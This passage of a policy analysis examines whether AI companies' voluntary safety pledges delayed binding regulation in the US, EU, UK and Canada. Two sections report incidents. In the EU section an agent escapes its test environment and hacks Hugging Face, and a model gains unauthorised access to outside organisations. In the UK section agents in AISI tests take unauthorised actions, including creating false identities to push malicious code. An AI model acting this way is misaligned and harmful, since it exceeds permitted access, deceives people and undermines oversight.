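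For most of this period, lawmakers had little evidence of whether the companies were keeping their promises. After a year, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers to describe their own progress, and six replied. In November 2024, Miller gathered similar self-reported updates, in which the companies said they were testing their models before release.

Wang and colleagues published the first systematic check in 2025. Their indicators, such as whether a company had an "insider threat detection program", came from the text of the eight commitments. Two researchers separately scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

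The average of 53% conceals a very wide range:

| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| July 2023 signers, average | 69% |
| September 2023 signers, average | 45% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |

Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but the September signers had nearly as long as the first group, so time probably explains little of the difference between those two groups. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Some later signers mostly did not develop their own models, so a promise to guard model weights was less relevant to them.

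Companies still scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The figures differ because Palantir has a score of zero in one place and full marks in the other, but the item ranks last either way. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no such models automatically received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

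Low scores for security are the hardest to interpret, because a company has good reason not to publish how it protects its model weights. The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The 53% average counts every indicator equally, so joining a forum for sharing information earns as much credit as restricting access to model weights. The average therefore does not show that the public received about half of what a law would have delivered. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the results also cannot show whether the pledge changed their conduct. The scores appeared after the 2023–24 Congress had ended, too late to influence its decisions.

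### Whether the pledge displaced a federal law

Congress had little for the commitments to displace, which weakens the case for displacement. Schumer's plan was serious, since he controlled the Senate's agenda, but it was a plan to develop bills and contained no legislative text. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was more specific and had support from both parties, but it never reached a vote. Even in July 2023, when enthusiasm was high, Axios described getting a bipartisan bill to Biden's desk as incredibly difficult. Republicans controlled the House, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate.

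In these statements and hearings, several senators cited the pledge as a reason to legislate, either because it was too weak on its own or because it showed what companies could do. None cited it as a reason to wait, but this is only weak evidence that nobody in Congress saw it that way. Most of the senators who spoke already wanted a law, and their opponents rarely had to explain themselves because no licensing bill came to a vote. A member who thought the pledge had made legislation less urgent could simply have done nothing.

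Congress would probably have passed no frontier safety law by January 2025 even without the pledge. Schumer had chosen his slow timetable before the companies signed, and the leading supporters of legislation kept pressing for a law afterwards. Hawley complained at the July hearing that the Senate had talked for years about acting against the big technology companies with "absolutely zero movement" on meaningful legislation. Congress's wider difficulties, examined in a later section, would also have remained. There is no good evidence that the pledge changed the minds of a substantial number of undecided members who were ready to support a licensing law, which it would have had to do to make the difference.

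The pledge could more plausibly have influenced the administration, which had spent weeks negotiating with the companies and had an achievement to defend. But the administration was already drafting the executive order when the companies signed, and it issued binding rules about three months later. The order's reach was modest, probably more because of the limits of presidential power than because of the pledge. A president would have needed Congress to create a new licensing agency.

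The commitments led to some codification, but it was partial and brief. The executive order made a few of the promises compulsory for the largest developers, and its repeal made them voluntary again. Congress codified none of the promises during this period. The companies had said their commitments would last until regulation replaced them, and as of January 2025 no federal law had done so.

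## The European Union: self-regulation proposed and rejected for foundation models

European Union governments that preferred self-regulation to a law had to say so openly, unlike members of Congress with the same preference. In November 2023, when a law was almost finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed in writing that codes of conduct replace legal duties for foundation models, the large models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. Their proposal was rejected within three weeks.

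### The offer of "mandatory self-regulation"

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones. According to the law firm White & Case, rules for general-purpose models first appeared in the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member governments, in closed meetings known as trilogues.

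Spain, which chaired the Council's side, favoured a tiered scheme with stricter duties for the most powerful models. At a technical committee meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) writes that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told the privacy association IAPP that when he left the room, he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

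Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper (an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations). They welcomed the Act as a whole but argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed a few weeks earlier.

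The mandatory part was publishing a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where its limits are. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of studies on bias and the red-teaming done to check security. "Best practices within the developers community" would have determined much of its content. A public body could have checked the cards and helped to write guidelines. The governments also rejected the tiered scheme, so the most powerful models would have faced no extra duties.

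The governments wanted no sanctions at first. Penalties could follow only after an observation period of unspecified length, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches. Officials would then have had to analyse the failures and assess the impact of a penalty system before setting one up, and the governments did not commit to creating one even at that stage. The plan was therefore much closer to a voluntary commitment than the word "mandatory" suggests.

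Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had the most at stake. France and Germany argued that strict rules would hurt domestic developers like these. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes the two companies' political connections. Mistral was founded only in April 2023 and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. As a minister in 2022, he had said "we need more regulation". Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers urged the government to regulate applications rather than models, and the three governments then drew the same distinction in their paper.

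American companies lobbied too, but according to the same group, people involved in the negotiations noticed that Microsoft, Google and others lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

The governments mainly wanted European competitors to OpenAI and Google, and they offered Parliament self-regulation in return for dropping the duties. They did not claim that AI companies had earned trust by keeping earlier promises. They did not mention the White House commitments, and the European codes they had in mind did not yet exist.

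### What Parliament kept and what it gave up

A Parliament official said of the paper, "This is a declaration of war," according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress on foundation models. In December, after 36 hours of talks, they reached a deal that included legal duties for all foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models, and the stricter tier that the three governments had opposed.

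| | The three governments' proposal | The AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | A model card | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| The most powerful models | No extra duties | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |
| Role of codes | In place of legal duties | One way to show compliance with them |

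Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the models. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), free open-source models are exempt from these two duties but not from the rules on copyright and training content.

The stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. *Article 55* requires the provider to test the model, including by red-teaming, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of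 the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Several of these duties resemble the White House commitments but are legally binding.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Parliament gave up most of the binding obligations it had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, to reach the deal. It also reports that GPT-4 was the only system above the computing threshold in early 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

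The law was therefore weaker than Parliament's text, but the offer of self-regulation was probably not the main reason. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, and they needed only one more government to block the Act in the Council. Even if they had not proposed codes, they would have had that power and wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, so Parliament would still have had to offer them something. The concessions are better evidence that the two companies and their governments influenced the law than that a voluntary commitment displaced binding rules.

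### A voluntary code inside a binding law

The Act still provided for a code of practice, but backed it with legal duties. Article 55 requires providers in general terms to assess and reduce risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how to do so. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

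The transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. It requires each signatory to write a safety framework with the same basic design as the companies' own responsible scaling policies.

However, the code adds requirements that a company acting alone could leave out. Signers must give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each new model. They must all consider the same four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They still decide how much risk is acceptable, but must justify their criteria.

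The duties apply even to companies that refuse to sign the code. Signers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while non-signers must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signers on whether they keep to the code. But signing does not guarantee compliance. Only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

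The first 26 signers included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after lobbying against rules for their models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements.

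The code did prevent one kind of binding rule. The EU AI Act's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024) allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no code was finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Commission judged the code adequate, so it did not need to use that power. Legislators had planned for this outcome, and the duties in Article 55 stayed in force either way. But a lenient code could still weaken the law in practice, because officials will largely use it to judge whether signers comply.

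### Enforcement and delay in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the Act had scheduled. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

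*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission can fine a company for refusing a formal request.

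The law may not cover these incidents, however. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts testing beyond the AI Office's authority. In November the Commission was still asking both companies for details, including how they had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of Parliament asked EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

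The EU did delay other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The law also softened companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, but added a ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

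In the opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators justified the amendments by saying that technical standards and the national bodies meant to oversee the rules were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The organisations writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated. Supporters also cited simplification and Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and complains that the changes only gave Brussels more time.

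None of these explanations refers to companies' safety promises. The rules for frontier models, where companies had promised most, took effect on schedule, while the postponed rules cover uses of AI that the frontier companies' commitments hardly address. If voluntary commitments had caused the delay, the rules for frontier models should have been postponed first.

### Why the substitute lost

The three governments proposed self-regulation too late. By November 2023 the Act had been under negotiation for more than two years, and they wanted most of it to pass. If they had insisted on self-regulation, they would have risked losing the whole law and being blamed for it. Opponents of a licensing law in Congress did not face that risk.

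Parliament's position probably mattered even more. Its members had voted 499 to 28 in June 2023 for duties on foundation models, and the Act could not pass without their consent. The European elections of June 2024 put both sides under pressure to settle, which helps explain why Parliament accepted weaker duties but not why it insisted on any.

The proposal was also easy to attack because the governments were asking Parliament to replace legal duties with codes that nobody had written yet, and had stated in writing that breaches would at first carry no sanctions. Parliament might have found it harder to reject a finished set of commitments with well-known signatories and some record of compliance.

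Lawmakers explicitly chose law over self-regulation, so the case is strong evidence that offering a voluntary substitute does not always displace binding rules. It is weaker evidence about what happens earlier in the process. If the three governments had secured agreement on codes of conduct before June 2023, Parliament might never have voted for the duties it later defended.

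## The United Kingdom: binding rules promised and postponed

British ministers decided against a general AI law before any company had made them a safety pledge, and then spent more than a year collecting pledges. In July 2024 Labour won a general election after promising binding rules for the leading developers. It had enough votes in Parliament to pass them, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so.

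### A decision that came before the pledges

The Conservative government set out its policy in a white paper in March 2023, four months before the White House pledge. Existing regulators, such as those for competition and data protection, would apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. The policy created no new legal duties for developers and did not legally require regulators to consider the principles. A 2025 history of British AI regulation, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, traces this light-touch strategy to 2022.

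Company pledges therefore cannot explain the original choice. But the white paper dealt mainly with how people use AI, and the government had no plan for a frontier AI law that a pledge could have displaced. It acknowledged this gap only in February 2024, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied to a consultation on the white paper. In that reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers accepted that existing regulators might miss significant risks from the most capable general-purpose models and leave their developers unaccountable. About a third of respondents to one part of the consultation thought the framework needed more legislation. From then on, ministers had to choose between a law for these developers and continued reliance on pledges, which could themselves have influenced that choice.

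### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Beforehand, his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to seven frontier AI companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. The government also issued a guide to nine safety practices, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection of model weights and safeguards that grow with a model's capabilities.

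At the summit, governments and companies agreed that both should help test the next generation of models, before and after release. Leading companies promised to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), priority access to their models. Its specialists work inside the government and study what models can do, but they have no power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

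Sunak had said the week before that he would not "rush to regulate" because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also argued that governments needed their own experts because companies should not assess themselves. He did not claim that the companies had made AI safe, but his plan depended on their cooperation, since the institute could study unreleased models only if companies chose to share them.

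The next summit, in Seoul, produced the joint pledge on frontier safety frameworks on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They came from North America, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish its framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to assign staff and resources to implement it.

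The Seoul pledge was easier to check than most of the White House commitments because it had a deadline and required a public document. Several companies published one. Writing from Paris, Wildeford listed frameworks that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42 had launched around the summit, and an updated one from Google DeepMind.

### The government's conditions for a law

In its February 2024 reply, DSIT described voluntary measures as part of an approach that was "right today", but it expected every country to need binding rules eventually. It thought voluntary measures could prove "incommensurate to the risk", in which case countries would want some binding ones. Taken alone, that passage means that inadequate voluntary measures would prompt legislation.

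The conditions that DSIT set later in the same document are much harder to satisfy. Ministers would consider binding measures only if:

1. existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
2. they were not sufficiently confident that all the relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
3. existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively;
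4. they were confident that a law would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

All of these conditions had to be met at once, so in practice the commitments were much more a reason to delay a law than a trigger for one. They could block a law by themselves, because the second condition would not be met if ministers trusted the companies to keep their word. Even if companies broke their commitments, a law would not follow unless the other conditions were also met.

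On a strict reading, one important company's refusal to cooperate would have met the second condition. But ministers did not define how much confidence was enough, appoint anyone independent to judge compliance or set a date for a decision. AISI could not judge compliance because its job was to test models, and DSIT stressed that the institute was not a regulator.

Ministers also doubted voluntary measures, warning that intense competition could make companies' commercial incentives diverge from the public good and that a larger number of developers would make promises harder to oversee. They had begun to outline a law that would cover only the few developers of the most powerful systems, which officials might identify by the computing power used in training and by tests of what the models could do. DSIT promised to consult experts that summer and publish an update by the end of 2024.

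This is clear evidence that a government waited while it tried out voluntary commitments. It accepted that there was a gap in the law, expected to legislate and made its confidence in the companies one of the tests for doing so. But it also feared that early rules would miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation, and these objections did not depend on any pledge. The commitments did not end work on a law either. In April 2024, The Verge, citing Bloomberg, reported that DSIT officials had started drafting legislation to regulate AI models. Sunak called a general election the day after the Seoul pledge, and his party lost power before the promised update was due.

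### Labour's short bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, as saying of the voluntary codes, "We would put it on a statutory footing." He also wanted to require frontier developers to release their safety data. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* cites press reports that DSIT intended the bill to make companies' existing commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

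This was a plan to codify voluntary commitments, as their defenders hope governments will. Labour had won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, so it did not need opposition votes. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's programme for the coming session, ministers said they would seek appropriate legislation for the most powerful models, but they did not list an AI bill.

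The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to hand over large models for AISI to test. They had expected to publish it before Christmas but had put it off until at least the summer. The newspaper's Labour sources said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

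The American explanation fits the timing best. Ministers were still planning a bill in the autumn of 2024, and its postponement became public about a month after Trump took office. Earlier that February, Britain had followed the United States in declining to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Critch and Luke's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* considers Britain's AI strategy in light of economic growth, the government's "number one mission". The evidence about the bill comes from unnamed Labour sources, who may have known only part of the story, but nothing else changed as much between the manifesto and the delay.

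Both governments had worried about growth and investment, so those concerns explain the general reluctance to regulate better than the change of course. Jirotka and Grieman (2025), academics who study responsible technology, wrote that the government seemed to fear "hobbling a potential cash cow". Copyright helps explain why the delay lasted so long. Musicians, writers and many members of the House of Lords were fighting the government over AI companies' use of creative work, and adding that dispute to a short safety bill made it much harder to finish. But ministers chose to combine the two subjects, and could have introduced the safety rules separately if they had thought them urgent.

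Falling public demand does not explain the delay. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reports a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people supported an AI regulator, 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI, and only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. A single poll cannot show whether the pledges had reduced support, but support this high is unlikely to have fallen far.

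None of the reported reasons for Labour's change of mind was that the companies were keeping their promises. Those promises were already in place when Labour committed itself to legislation, so their existence cannot explain the change.

### Voluntary testing as a reason to wait

The commitments may still have made it easier to postpone the bill. The bill's central requirement was access to models for testing, which leading companies were already giving AISI voluntarily. As in the economic model by Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary action had reduced the benefit of adding a law. Ministers could avoid a dispute with Washington while AISI kept testing models, at least while the companies cooperated.

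Kanishka Narayan, the Labour AI minister, came close to making this argument on 8 July 2026. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reports that he told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and that AISI already had access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He was using voluntary testing to defend the lack of a law, but he spoke almost two months after the King's Speech and may not have been explaining why ministers left the bill out.

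Later that month, AISI's own tests showed how hard the newest models were to contain. AISI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Models from several companies also broke into outside systems during tests that summer.

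The government did not immediately promise legislation after these incidents. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban AI that surpasses human abilities, but were exploring narrower measures. A week later, a government spokesperson said ministers "should not assume" that existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

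At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the outlet Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not ban training. Limits on training in Britain also give British users little protection from models trained in other countries.

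By 12 October ministers were taking a firmer line. Narayan (2026) told the House of Commons in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He said the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. AISI was now testing the latest generation, including a version of Google's Gemini 4, but the need for those talks shows how little control Britain had over the arrangement. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone.

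The government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill a week later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their models and require developers to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refused. Developers could fall under the law if an essential service, such as an energy company, used their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower aim of understanding how AI cyber incidents occur and preventing them from recurring. It adds that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so the amendment's effect would depend largely on rules that ministers had not yet written.

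Smith opposes the amendment, partly because Parliament had so little time to examine it and partly because Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Ministers therefore had a practical reason to fear that Britain would lose early access to new models under stricter rules, although companies were already delaying some releases there without a frontier AI law.

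### Whether the commitments displaced a British law

Labour's plan for binding rules had a much better chance of becoming law than the licensing proposal in the US Congress. Labour had promised the rules in its manifesto, worked on a bill and held a large majority. The main obstacle was the government's reluctance to proceed, so whether voluntary commitments displaced regulation in the UK depends on why ministers changed their minds.

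Under Sunak, the commitments probably contributed to a delay, since his government treated confidence in voluntary measures as a reason not to legislate. But he probably would not have passed a frontier AI law before the 2024 election even without them. His ministers already preferred light regulation and thought they understood too little about the risks. When they set their conditions for legislating, five months before they left office, they were still asking basic questions about what a law should cover.

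The commitments are less likely to have caused Labour's postponement in 2025. Without them, AISI would have had few unreleased models to test, and ministers would have had to either compel companies to provide access or abandon much of the institute's work. That would have strengthened the case for the bill but also made the bill more confrontational, because Britain would have been forcing unwilling American companies to provide access to their models just as it was trying to please the Trump administration. Ministers would probably still have postponed the bill, though doing so would have been politically harder.

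The omission from the 2026 King's Speech is harder to judge. Voluntary testing was established by then, and Narayan's July evidence suggests that ministers valued it as an alternative to legislation. The government changed its position that autumn and sought legal powers soon after serious incidents, as one would expect if confidence in voluntary measures had been holding back a law. However, the incidents would have increased pressure for a law even without the companies' promises. The commitments plausibly mattered more in 2026 than in 2025, but there is no good evidence that they were decisive.

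Parliament had not codified the Seoul commitments by November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release. It also noted that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about its safety.

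The promises could still become the basis of a law. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the Seoul principles could largely meet the need for model-level safety requirements, including compulsory testing before release. Kyle had proposed much the same two years earlier. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to develop a "new global code" for AI.

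## Canada and Australia: voluntary codes issued while laws were being drafted

Canada and Australia had each already written proposed binding rules when they issued a voluntary version for companies to follow in the meantime, whereas British ministers collected pledges before they had drafted a law. Neither Canada nor Australia has brought its binding rules into force.

### Canada's "critical bridge"

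The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law for businesses. AIDA would have regulated private companies' "high-impact" AI systems, those with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to a committee. Officials did not expect AIDA to take effect before 2025.

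ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill was introduced, and ministers wanted something in place before it took effect. On 27 September 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called it a "critical bridge" until AIDA came into force. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) listed measures for companies to apply "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA. The White House pledge had a similar expiry clause, but the Canadian code named a particular bill already before Parliament.

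In some respects the code went further than the American pledge. Developers of publicly available systems were supposed to arrange outside audits before release and describe the types of data they had trained on. All developers were supposed to keep a database of reported incidents. But the code did not assign anyone to check whether developers complied.

Fourteen organisations had signed the code by early November 2023, including BlackBerry and Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models. Six more joined 40 existing signatories in March 2025, according to the National Law Review. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's list still had 46 names in mid-2026, including IBM, Mastercard, a charity for blind people and the body that oversees Quebec's real estate brokers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic had not signed. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments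 suggest that their absence would have limited the code's effect on demand for a law.

The best-known objection came from Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, who thought the code was already too much regulation. He refused to support it, writing "We don't need more referees in Canada", as BetaKit's newsletter *The AI Times* reported. The business leaders whom the government quoted at the launch did not present the code as an alternative to a law. The Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, said it had been calling for Canada to lead on AI regulation and described the code as a step in that direction. However, governments choose such quotations to suit their announcements, and this one was still promoting its bill.

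### How the bill died

Champagne kept pursuing AIDA after launching the code, and within two months he proposed amendments that would have extended the bill to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. But the committee took up the privacy half of Bill C-27 first, got stuck on it, and never voted on AIDA's clauses. In the autumn of 2024 a dispute over government documents also blocked most business in the House, where the governing Liberals had no majority.

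On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued, which ends the session and all unfinished bills. An election followed in April. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains that a government that wanted any version of AIDA would have to introduce a new bill.

The code gave ministers something to say while the bill was delayed. In November 2024, the department's *Question Period Note* (2024) suggested a reply for Champagne in case members of Parliament asked how the code was reassuring Canadians. He could say that the code let companies address risks immediately, before AIDA became law. The reply may have made the delay more comfortable for ministers, but it still promised a law, and the disputes that held up the bill were unrelated to the code.

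At some point the department removed the words about binding regulation from the code. By mid-2026 the code, which the government had issued as a stopgap, had no stated end and no law to replace it.

### What the next minister did

The Liberals won the election under Mark Carney, who appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The Canadian Press' *New AI minister says Canada won't over-index on AI regulation* (2025) reports that he said the economy needed the benefits of AI, the United States and China did not want constraints, and regulating alone would be a "waste of time". The reasons it reports do not include the voluntary code. Solomon described the old bill as "not gone", but two weeks later he told The Logic (2025) that the government would not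 reintroduce it wholesale and was considering which parts to revive.

A year later the government published its plans in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). They include new privacy and online safety laws, C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. The government said it would "proactively work with frontier AI companies" to protect the country from the dangers of advanced systems. The law firm Miller Thomson concluded that ministers were not considering a comprehensive AI law for now. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) thought their outlook had barely changed since Solomon's first speech.

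By then a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had greatly increased pressure on the government. OpenAI had flagged the alleged attacker's ChatGPT account before the shooting and later said it would, in hindsight, have gone to the police. Solomon raised the possibility of a law requiring companies to report such cases. He said the government's approach to regulation was the same but "the urgency has changed", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. He then spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed to several safety changes.

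Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, argued that Altman was succeeding in offering internal changes in place of government oversight. Less than three months later, on 10 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which counts against this direct claim of displacement. The bill would require AI chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and take emergency measures when a user is in crisis. A new Digital Safety Commission could fine companies up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). The government wrote in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that a law was needed because "voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace" with the harm.

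OpenAI's promises may still have softened the bill. The government's summary lists emergency measures but does not mention a duty to report dangerous users to the police, which is what Solomon had threatened. Ministers have also left dozens of questions to later regulations, as Geist (2026) notes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

Bill C-34 is not yet law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a House committee had one day of testimony left in early December and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government now has a majority, so the bill has a much better chance of passing than AIDA had. But it addresses what chatbots and social media do to their users, especially children, and would not make the voluntary code's measures on audits and red-teaming legally binding.

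### Australia's two sets of guardrails

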